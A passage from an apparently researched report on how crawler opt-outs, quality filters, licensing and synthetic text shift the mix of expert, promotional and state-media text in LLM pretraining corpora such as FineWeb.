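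Both counts miss a lot of promotional text because its writers don't want it to look promotional. One example is content marketing, which is advice or information that a company publishes to attract customers. The magnesium shop might post an article called "Seven habits for better sleep", with sensible remarks about caffeine and bedtimes, and recommend its tablets under the fifth habit. WebOrganizer would probably classify the article as a "Listicle" or a "Tutorial", and a register classifier might choose How-to Instructions. The article would still promote the tablets, and a model trained on it would still be exposed to the claim that magnesium helps people sleep.

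The count can miss press releases that newspapers print. WebOrganizer has a format for organisations' own news, which should catch a release on the company's website. If a newspaper publishes the same text with a new headline, the classifier will probably label it a news article, because its input includes the newspaper's web address and the definition of the format depends partly on the publisher. Deduplication may also remove the company's copy, since it keeps only one of two nearly identical pages.

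The 18.8% figure also includes some text that isn't selling anything. WebOrganizer's product pages include university course descriptions, and its organisational news includes announcements by government agencies, such as a warning about a contaminated drug. The figure probably omits more disguised marketing than it wrongly includes of this kind of text, but nobody can measure how much from these labels.

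A finer set of labels might help. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) rates each document on 18 properties, including educational value, commercial bias, on a five-step scale that runs up to pure marketing, and content type, which has a category for press releases. A single page can therefore be instructional, educational and heavily commercial at once, as the article about sleep habits is. Idahl and colleagues have published ratings for more than three billion documents, mostly in European languages other than English. Commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most among six of those languages, so a share measured in English may not apply to other languages.

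Idahl and colleagues trained the model that produces these ratings on the judgements of larger models, and tested it against another large model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If all of these models fail to recognise skilful content marketing, their shared mistake will appear as agreement in the test. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

Researchers could instead count persuasive wording. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score a text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, authority, emotion and urgency, using word lists and simple rules. Most of the underlying features receive the score

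$$1 - e^{-0.5r},$$

where $r$ is the number of matches per 100 tokens. Two matches give a score of 0.63, and eight give 0.98, so further repetition adds almost nothing.

Gong and colleagues tested the index on English argumentative texts, not on training corpora. The index would be poor at distinguishing the doctors' writing from the shop's. Statistics and named sources raise the evidence score, and the doctors' review is full of them. Hedges lower the authority score, so the doctors would lose points for concluding that the tablets "might help some patients a little". This scoring is reasonable for an index of persuasion, since evidence persuades people and hedging often weakens a message. But it means that heavily persuasive wording isn't a sign that the writer is selling something, and Gong and colleagues state that their scores don't show whether a claim is true.

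### What withdrawal does to the mix

Withdrawal multiplies the ratio of persuasive to expert text by $(1-c_p)/(1-c_e)$, where $c_p$ and $c_e$ are the fractions of persuasive and expert text that are withdrawn. Withdrawal can change this ratio a lot while hardly changing the persuasive share of the whole corpus.

Suppose an invented corpus is 10% expert text, 15% persuasive text and 75% other text, and that it loses 55% of the expert text, 4% of the persuasive text and 10% of the rest. These figures come from the rates at which sites ban GPTBot, which are 55% for highly rated news outlets, 4% for shopping sites and close to 10% for popular sites in general. For now, the example uses them as if they were rates of token loss.

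| Kind of text | Before | Withdrawn | What remains | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 55% | 4.5 | 5.2% |
| Persuasive | 15 | 4% | 14.4 | 16.7% |
| Other | 75 | 10% | 67.5 | 78.1% |
| Total | 100 | | 86.4 | 100% |

The share of persuasive text rises from 15% to 16.7%, a change that someone auditing the whole corpus could easily miss. Meanwhile, the ratio of persuasive to expert text rises from 1.5 to 3.2.

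The two results differ so much because expert text is a small part of the corpus. Losing more than half of it changes the ratio directly, but shrinks the whole corpus by only 13.6%, so the persuasive share changes much less.

Which result matters more depends on what the model is learning. The overall share of persuasive text is probably the better guide to general habits of style, and its rise of 1.7 percentage points is small. But a model learns about magnesium and sleep mostly from pages that discuss magnesium, so for that topic the ratio of sellers to doctors matters much more. A topic's own ratio may also be very different from the average, because thousands of shops sell magnesium but few companies have a reason to write about medieval tax records.

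The ratio rises sharply only if experts in general withdraw their writing at a rate similar to that of highly rated newspapers. If they withdrew it at the 9% rate for education sites, the ratio would reach only 1.58 and the persuasive share 15.8%.

### From blocked sites to missing tokens

Those withdrawal rates are shares of sites, so a newspaper with two million articles counts the same as a football club with three pages. Since large sites ban crawlers more often, the share of text lost can be greater than the share of sites that withdraw.

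Some sites' crawler bans don't shrink the training corpus, because developers would have filtered out the blocked pages anyway. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 200 billion, or about 12%, after cleaning and deduplication. Other sites may also carry the same text. If a news agency supplies a report to fifty papers and forty of them ban crawlers, a developer can still collect it from the other ten.

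The biggest difference comes from old crawls, which a new ban doesn't affect. FineWeb includes Common Crawl releases going back to 2013, and developers can still train on all of them, including copies of pages that have since closed. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each release, so a page that is in ten releases may appear ten times.

Suppose half of the invented corpus comes from crawls before the bans, so the withdrawal rates apply only to the other half. The corpus then loses 27.5% of its expert text and 2% of its persuasive text, and the ratio of persuasive to expert text rises from 1.5 to about 2.0 instead of 3.2.

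Old crawls are less useful for new subjects. A 2019 review of magnesium trials remains useful if little has changed since. But every page about a drug that reached the market last year is recent, so the full withdrawal rates apply. The effect of opt-outs should therefore appear first in what models learn about recent products, research and events, and spread to older subjects only as developers replace their old data.

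### High-quality news in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's first 2020 release with one from 2025, each with more than 170 billion tokens. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. In a release of 170 billion tokens, that would be a drop from about 780 million to 440 million.

The decline is consistent with selective withdrawal, and a loss of about two-fifths is large for these outlets. But the decline can't be dated from only two releases. Few news sites banned CCBot before late 2023, so a fall that began in 2021 would need another cause. The outlets' share could also have shrunk because Common Crawl collected more from other sites.

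The change is also small in absolute terms. These outlets provide far less than 1% of FineWeb, even though news articles make up 9% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, so most news text must come from outlets with a lower rating or none. A fall of 0.2 percentage points won't noticeably alter the average sentence in FineWeb, but it could matter for subjects that few other outlets cover, such as investigations into a particular company.

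Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report growth in text from hyperpartisan sites, but their figures conflict. In one part of the paper, the right-leaning share grows from 19.3% to 24.8% between 2020 and 2025, and the left-leaning share from 18.9% to 22.4%. Elsewhere, the combined share grows from 27.7% to 31.0% over the same years, although the separate 2020 shares add up to 38.2%. The discussion gives increases of 43.5% for the right and 54.6% for the left, comparing the periods before and after 2023. Different lists of sites and different denominators may explain some of the conflict. All the figures show growth, but they don't support any particular estimate of its size.

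### State media

The clearest shift so far is among news outlets that governments own, fund or control. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected every page from such outlets that they could find in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles. Removing duplicates across releases would leave 58 million.

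The outlets come from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each company on a seven-level scale based on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues treated the three most controlled levels as state-controlled and the other four as independent. The independent group includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, and the controlled group includes Russia's RT. The researchers then used a language model to match the outlets to web addresses, checked the addresses by hand, and counted the pages in each release.

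State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share rose in two jumps, from about 40% to about 60% in the middle of 2016, and then to 93% within a year of the middle of 2024.

According to Li and colleagues, the two jumps have different causes. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while pages from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. They attribute the 2024 jump to publishers opting out of crawling.

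A rise in the controlled share of pages from 60% to 93% takes the ratio of controlled to independent pages from 1.5 to about 13. If the number of controlled pages had stayed constant, the withdrawal formula implies that independent outlets would have had to lose almost 90% of theirs. This is more than the bans by reputable news sites in general would suggest, but a few organisations could cause it. Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada, where all the state media in the dataset are independent, together account for 18 million English pages. If their national broadcasters closed their sites to crawlers, the dataset would lose most of its independent text.

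Li and colleagues base this explanation on the page counts and acknowledge that other changes in how Common Crawl collects pages may affect the trend. Comparing the counts with when each broadcaster changed its robots.txt would make the case stronger.

The size of the shift also depends on the year of the labels. Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 assessments to every year. In 2025, the monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled, so a Voice of America article from 2015 counts as state-controlled. This matters in the English data, where the United States has more pages than any other country. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%, but the ratio of controlled to independent pages grows about ninefold, compared with about twentyfold under the 2025 labels.

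State media are also a tiny part of FineWeb. They made up 0.36% of all English pages in 2013, reached 0.6% in early 2017 and fell to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above gives each group's share of all pages. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.013%. As in the invented corpus, the ratio changed dramatically because one group nearly disappeared, while the other's share of the whole corpus barely changed.

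Even a small amount of text can dominate a narrow subject. Li and colleagues examined state-controlled media from Russia and Ukraine and found about 216,000 free English articles from the Russian side, more than fifty times the 4,000 from the Ukrainian side. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements extracted from these articles. Private newspapers also write about Crimea, so these percentages are not shares of all the training text on the subject.

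State media also make up a larger share of the text in languages with little other web text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of the state media pages come from state-controlled outlets. A large share isn't always a sign of government propaganda. State media supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those pages come from independent broadcasters.

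WorldStateMedia compares state-controlled news with independent news, which is different from comparing marketers with experts. Qatar's Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled, but experienced journalists with editors produce much of its reporting. Independent broadcasters also publish plenty of celebrity news. WorldStateMedia provides good evidence that opt-outs can transform the balance between two kinds of source in a real training corpus within about a year, but little evidence of how far the balance between doctors and supplement shops has moved.

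### Why the educational score rose

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran FineWeb-Edu's grading model on 10,000 FineWeb passages from each release since 2015. The share that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% to 9.7%, which seems to contradict the idea that careful writing is disappearing from the web.

A collapse of academic and reference writing would probably lower the score. Wettig and colleagues used the same model to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from their 200 billion. Academic writing rose from 2.7% of the original text to 9.7% of the selection, and knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, while product pages fell from 11.5% to 4.1%. High scores are therefore much more common for expert text than for sales pages, and the rise in FineWeb's scores counts against any claim that sales pages are taking over the web.

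However, a substantial loss of expert text could hide behind the average. Wettig and colleagues' figures imply that about 54% of the academic text made it into the selection, compared with 15% of the corpus as a whole. Suppose that half of all academic writing then disappeared and everything else stayed the same. The share of text above the same cut-off would fall only from 15% to about 14.5%. The observed rise of 1.4 percentage points could easily cover a decline of that size. (The cut-off in this calculation is not quite the one that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used, so it is only a rough guide.)

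The largest known withdrawal, by newspapers, could move the score in the wrong direction, making a corpus look a little more educational. News articles were 9.0% of the original corpus but only 6.7% of the selection, so they score below average. If half of them disappeared, the share of text above the cut-off would rise slightly, to about 15.2%.

Disguised marketing can also push the score up. Idahl and colleagues point out that a document can rate well for educational value while containing heavy commercial bias. If companies have replaced some of their plain sales pages with helpful-looking guides, both the educational share and the amount of disguised marketing would go up. Chatbots may also have contributed to the rise since late 2022, because they produce a great deal of tidy explanatory prose that people publish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data can't distinguish these explanations from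 a real improvement.

Researchers could measure this more directly by applying the classifiers that Wettig and colleagues have published to FineWeb's dated releases and counting the product pages, academic articles and press releases in each one. They could also compare register labels between editions, since the newer collection that *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes also includes them, although any difference could come from changes in crawling and cleaning. Either count would still miss content marketing, but it would compare sellers' writing with experts' writing instead of one kind of news with another.

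## Do filtering, licensing and hired experts make up the loss?

Developers discard most of Common Crawl, repeat some of what remains during training, and add text that they have bought, commissioned or generated. These measures could make up for some of the expert writing that has left the open web, but they differ a lot in cost and in who can use them.

### How a quality filter learns what to keep

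The best-documented quality filter is the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Having a large model read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they had one read a sample and trained a far smaller model to imitate its marks:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, read 460,000 random web pages and scored the educational value of each from 0 to 5.
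2. A small embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The team fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's score from those numbers. They used 410,000 pages for this and kept 50,000 for testing.
4. The regression scored every page in FineWeb, and the team kept the pages that scored at least 3 after rounding. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

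The filter reached an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. This score falls when the filter keeps pages that Llama would reject or rejects pages that Llama would keep.

The result depends on Llama's instructions. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it carries advertisements. It earns a third point if it is coherent and introduces ideas from a school curriculum, and the top marks go to material that schoolchildren could follow. Penedo and colleagues chose this level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. Llama would therefore mark down the doctors' review of the magnesium trials for its complexity, but would not mark down the shop's page for selling a product.

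Other filters are trained on examples of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a developer picks a small set of high-quality documents, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the top-scoring fraction of the web. The result depends on the examples. The filter for DCLM, another open corpus, was trained mostly on conversations with GPT-4, as Wettig and colleagues point out, so it favours pages that resemble a chatbot's answers. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which makes it only a stand-in for benchmark scores.

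### What filters do to advertising

Even so, these filters remove a lot of promotional text. Wettig and colleagues ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters separately on their corpus, keeping the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens each time. The table shows the percentage of tokens in each format.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
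| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and short adverts | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisations' "about us" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the four promotional formats | 18.8 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

A developer's choice of filter can matter more than the closures. The FineWeb-Edu filter cut the ratio of promotional text to academic writing and knowledge articles from about 3 to 0.35, and DCLM's filter cut it to 0.43. These are seven- to ninefold reductions. In the invented example of withdrawal, removing more than half of expert text roughly doubled the ratio.

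Filtering doesn't make up for the closures, though. If half of the expert text never reaches the filter, the ratio of other text to expert text after filtering is still twice what it would have been. Both filters also cut news articles, the kind of writing that publishers have withdrawn the most.

The promotional text that gets through filtering tends to look like an article. By these figures, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 5% of the text on product pages but 11% of organisations' news, not far below its average of 15%. The DCLM filter kept less than 3% of organisations' news, so this is a weakness of the FineWeb-Edu filter, not of filtering in general.

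Simpler filters do worse. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-language AI platform, describes advertisements and search-optimised pages that got through its first two rounds of filtering. Its developers then built an education classifier modelled on FineWeb-Edu's and found leftover adverts among the low-scoring pages. In medicine, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes health text as a small fraction of web corpora, which commercial pages dilute further. To address this, it uses a topic classifier to cut each source to under a tenth of its size, then scores the remaining pages for educational quality and for how many medical terms they use, although a supplement shop's pages can use those terms too.

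Removing duplicates can even increase the share of advertising in the data. Penedo and colleagues deleted every page in a 2013 crawl that also appeared in later crawls. The remaining 10% contained more adverts and lists of keywords than the deleted 90%, probably because good pages stay online for years and crawlers keep returning to them. The team switched to removing duplicates only within each crawl.

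### Can marketing pass as education?

The most direct test comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters they tested scored the rewrites higher than the originals. The FineWeb-Edu filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and its decision changed on 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures), which is a lot for a filter that normally accepts about one page in ten.

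The bias comes partly from the large model whose scores the filter imitates. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people score 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower. However, the raters were master's students, and the sample consisted of the pages whose scores had risen most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

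None of these pages came from marketers trying to get past a filter. But a company that practises generative engine optimisation already has a reason to write in a neutral, encyclopaedic style, and that style would also help its pages get into FineWeb-Edu.

Idahl and colleagues looked for marketing that filtering had missed by labelling 10,000 pages from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA. The higher tiers had better writing on average, but the "high" tier still included pages with heavy commercial bias or nothing but marketing. Developers could use these labels to filter pages directly by commercial bias, but Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether this produces a better model.

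Filtering could also become less useful as models grow and train for longer. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as it helped. Small models did better on the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough, partly because the strictest filter left only 2% of the text to repeat. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole of Common Crawl could give better results than training on a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

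A developer who followed that advice would put the product pages and press releases back into the training data. Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they predicted text from three other corpora, which wouldn't show whether a model had become more promotional. They accept that false text could do harm if it looks exactly like good text, but they found little of it in Common Crawl. Content marketing is a harder case because it can look like good text and be true but incomplete.

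### Filtering out propaganda

Few developers have built filters specifically to remove persuasive text. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did so to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data for *TildeOpen LLM*, a model from the Latvian company Tilde that covers 34 European languages. They first filtered by web address, using blacklists of propaganda sites, many of which are banned in the EU.

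The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the researchers grouped the documents into 200 clusters by the words they tended to share. They then deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Someone has to compile a blacklist, and it removes only the outlets on it, so it misses propaganda that has spread to other sites. Deleting whole topics catches those copies but also deletes everyone else's writing on the same subjects, such as an exiled historian's account of the war. The model then loses some of the best evidence against the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, but these tests don't show whether the model's political slant changed.

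The method would work even less well against marketing. Nobody keeps a blacklist of companies that publish one-sided advice, and deleting all text about magnesium would remove what doctors write along with what shops write.

### Giving the remaining experts more weight

A developer can also leave the pages unchanged but adjust how often training uses them. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes selection, choosing which documents to keep, from reweighting, choosing how much of each kind to sample.

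In principle, reweighting can undo selective withdrawal exactly. If withdrawal has doubled the ratio of persuasive to expert text, sampling each remaining expert page twice as often relative to persuasive pages restores the old ratio. If expert text has shrunk by 55% and persuasive text by 4%, the factor is about 2.1. That is well within normal practice, since Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same data. Restoring independent state media's 2013 share of FineWeb's English pages, however, would take about 17 repetitions.

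Repeating the remaining articles restores their share of the training data but doesn't recover the missing ones. When too few young men answer a survey, pollsters can count each response from a young man twice, which works if the men who answered resemble those who didn't. Newspapers that still allow crawlers probably don't resemble those that block them, because the ones that block them are more often outlets rated highly for factual reporting.

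In practice, researchers have used reweighting to raise benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of formats and another 512 on random mixtures of topics. They used the results to fit a statistical model that predicted test performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance on two benchmarks, one of exam-style knowledge and one of common sense. The chosen format mixture raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9% of the training data and cut product pages from 11.5% to 5.3%. Combining the chosen topic and format mixtures raised a larger model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%, about as much as the FineWeb-Edu filter did. Using the combined mixture and the filter together raised it to 56.2%.

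A developer who only wants better benchmark scores ends up with a training mixture that has more academic text and less advertising, which is good news for anyone worried about closures. But the same mixture cut the share of news articles from 9.0% to 3.1%. These benchmarks contain hardly any questions that a newspaper would help to answer, and a developer following the procedure would see no sign that reporting was missing.

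### Licences

Filtering and weighting can't add text that a developer doesn't already have. To recover text that publishers have closed off, a developer has to pay for it or find another copy.

OpenAI's deal with News Corp is still the largest reported news licensing deal. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year for a license that covers training Amazon's models. Academic publishers have sold access too. Wiley reported $23 million in 2024 from a deal that let a technology company train on its academic and professional books, and Informa, which owns the journal publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed an initial $10 million from Microsoft.

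Publishers continue to sign new deals with AI companies. Condé Nast has signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*), and the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). More than 40 publishers, including The New York Times and The Economist, have joined SPUR, a coalition setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

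However, many of these agreements may add little to training data. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming a smaller part of them. Publishers increasingly sell the right to show or summarise their articles in an answer. Yahoo's agreement with the new Internet Licensing Collective, for instance, pays publishers for content used in AI search, as Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

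Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026. Until then it had relied on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the payment with election night. If so, Anthropic probably wanted current election results more than old articles to train on.

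A licence for search lets a chatbot fetch a good article, but the chatbot still relies on its training when it doesn't search and when it judges which fetched pages are reliable.

### Books and the law

Books may be a larger source of expert text than all the news deals together. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to court records in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A million books of 100,000 words hold about 130 billion tokens, nearly as many as a single FineWeb release. At $20 a copy, they would cost $20 million. Many would be novels or bad advice, but a developer who chooses the titles can favour textbooks. Books can't supply very recent findings, such as the results of last month's drug trial.

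US courts have not settled whether AI training on copyrighted work needs permission. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that training on books and scanning bought copies were fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Two days after the ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* found for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to their market, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

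If the *Bartz* reasoning holds, a company can train on a medical textbook by buying one copy. Training on newspaper articles obtained through a subscription would still carry legal risk if the newspaper blocks the company's crawler and forbids AI use in its subscription terms.

### Paywalled text that got in anyway

Some paywalled text is already in the open corpora. When The Washington Post analysed C4 in 2023, nytimes.com was the fourth-largest source, although The New York Times was already limiting free reading at the time of the 2019 crawl. A later investigation by The Atlantic, which Common Crawl disputes, suggests that other Common Crawl data also contains paywalled articles.

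Nobody knows how much paywalled text is in the training data. Wettig and colleagues label pages that are incomplete because of a paywall, a login or some other cut, and these pages supply 0.9% of their tokens. That figure leaves out paywalled articles that were collected in full, which would be labelled as news.

Articles withdrawn from the open web also enter training data through copies on aggregators and mirror sites. The facts survive, but they may appear under the name of a site with no reputation for fact-checking.

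Older and more popular articles are more likely to leak in these ways. A famous investigation has dozens of copies, but a specialist newsletter on kidney medicine may have none.

### Hired experts

AI companies also pay experts to write for them. Mercor, one of several firms that recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals for AI laboratories, announced in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day.

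If the contractors cost $75 an hour and write 200 words an hour, they would produce about 1.5 billion words a year, or 2 billion tokens. That is about six times the drop in the volume of text from highly rated news outlets between the 2020 and 2025 FineWeb releases.

Hired experts, though, produce a different kind of text from the writing that has been withdrawn. They mostly write example answers, compare a chatbot's replies, and draw up the grading criteria used to reward good replies in later training. Nearly all of this work is used in post-training, after the model has learned most of its facts. A doctor can teach the model to admit uncertainty about magnesium as a treatment, but she is much less likely to be running a new trial of it. No AI lab hires reporters to attend court cases and record what witnesses said for its model.

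### Synthetic text

Text written or rewritten by a model enters earlier, during pretraining, and in far larger amounts. Microsoft reported in 2024 that synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens for its Phi-4 model. In Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Idahl and colleagues cite a 2025 project, BeyondWeb, that reported 7.7 times faster training after systematically rephrasing its documents. Some of these corpora are public, so smaller developers benefit too.

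A model trained on medical journals while they were on the open web can generate text that passes on what they contained, so synthetic text can substitute for older expert writing. That text can't include later findings unless someone gives the model the new papers.

Developers sometimes rephrase low-quality web pages in the style of Wikipedia to make them more useful, which is the same operation that raised filter scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment. Rephrasing the magnesium shop's page this way would remove its exclamation marks and buy button, which a model might have used to identify it as a sales page and rely on it less. The page would still claim that magnesium helps people sleep and still omit the disappointing trials.

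### Who can make up the loss?

The FineWeb-Edu classifier, Wettig and colleagues' format labels, and Idahl and colleagues' ratings for commercial bias are public and free for any developer to use, and they are good at removing obvious advertising. An academic group with a modest budget can therefore keep product pages from dominating its corpus, even if many newspapers have withdrawn from the open web.

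Replacing the missing text takes money, and often means keeping the data private. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on licences, books and contractors may well end up with a larger share of expert writing in its training data than it had in 2022, when it mostly used text from the web. An open project usually can't match this, even with a generous donor, because it publishes its data. It could buy and scan a textbook, but it couldn't then post the scan for others to download.

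Open developers who respect both opt-outs and copyright can use *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which gathers eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Bergmanis and colleagues drew on it for TildeOpen. Such a collection can include plenty of research papers and government documents, but it will be short of recent commercial journalism and textbooks, which publishers rarely release under open licences. Less scrupulous developers can ignore robots.txt and collect the closed pages for free, so among developers with little money, those who respect opt-outs and copyright lose the most. Training experiments are needed to measure how obeying opt-outs affects a model's measured performance.

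All this describes what the leading laboratories could do. Penedo and colleagues observe that companies often treat their methods of selecting training data as trade secrets, and a licensing announcement doesn't show whether the articles went into pretraining or how often the model saw them. Outside researchers can count the press releases in FineWeb but not in the corpora behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't tell whether those models have lost or gained expert text.

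## What happens when expert text is removed or persuasive text replaces it?

To test this concern directly, researchers would train two identical models on corpora that differ only in that one has sellers' pages where the other has doctors' pages. No published experiment does exactly this. The closest ones remove text from publishers that have opted out, train models on a single kind of text, add copyrighted books and newspapers to a corpus, or continue training a finished model on viral posts.

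### Deleting the sites that opted out

For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, banned all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers. They applied the bans to pages from old crawls too, although most developers can still use those pages.

The deletion removed 8% of the tokens, and news, science and health sites lost the most. Fan and colleagues sorted both versions of the corpus with the WebOrganizer classifiers and found that the shares of news articles and of science and technology pages had fallen, the share of personal blogs had risen, and little else had changed.

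They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten standard tests of science, common sense and language, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained after they also removed 1,158 news publishers (another 4% of the tokens), averaged 42.6%.

The reduced corpus's small lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, which measures how well a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on the reduced corpus scored 57.5% and the one trained on the full corpus scored 52.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Without that test, the full corpus leads by 41.4% to 41.1%, and neither lead means much.

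Fan and colleagues call the difference in performance between two such models the data compliance gap. They found almost no gap for general knowledge, but they did find one on two kinds of question in Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions sorted by type. The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to fool a language model. The researchers suggest that science and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

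The second weakness is more relevant to this report than any exam score, because a model that accepts doctored claims more easily may also accept a seller's claims more easily. But the evidence for it is one result from one pair of small models, and the newspaper explanation is a guess.

### Why so little changed

One reason is that copies of the deleted articles remained on other sites. One personal website, for example, had republished a New York Times report about a quantum computing laboratory at Google. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 words or tokens with a Times article made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still made up 0.267% of the reduced one.

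For Medical Xpress, a health news site that blocks AI crawlers, the share fell only slightly, from 0.702% to 0.637%. Much of its matching text originated elsewhere. One article, about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, came from Stanford University's medical centre and also appeared on another health site. Universities want news of their research repeated, so closing Medical Xpress to crawlers withheld material closer to publicity than to independent reporting.

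Facts also spread in other people's words, which a search for matching passages can't detect. If a newspaper reports that a drug has failed its trial, bloggers and forum users will discuss the result without copying the article. This probably explains why removing the news publishers did not lower the model's performance on political claims or on facts that change over time, where Fan and colleagues had expected newspapers to matter.

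Another reason is that the tests can't detect the loss of an ability the models never learned. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, the models scored 20.8% and 20.2%, about what guessing would give.

The most specific test of lost journalism has the same problem. Fan and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 four-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the opted-out sites answered 27.5%. With 1,000 questions, a gap this small could easily be luck, though Fan and colleagues treat it as a loss of knowledge. GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8% correctly without being shown the articles. Some of those answers may be clever guesses, but a large model clearly has more of this knowledge to lose.

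FineWeb-Edu's filter had already removed most plain advertising, so educational pages from other sites replaced the publishers' text and kept the training set at 100 billion tokens. The experiment therefore tests the loss of expert text much better than it tests the arrival of persuasive text. A developer who used unfiltered Common Crawl would have replaced the publishers' text partly with product pages.

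Fan and colleagues conclude that developers should respect opt-outs, and some already do. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes applying current crawler bans to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart in the same way. This removed more tokens from English than from the other languages.

### Where the loss does appear

Medicine is the exception to the general result. Nine medical sites among the 50 largest that Fan and colleagues removed, including WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA Network, together held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for ten large news sites.

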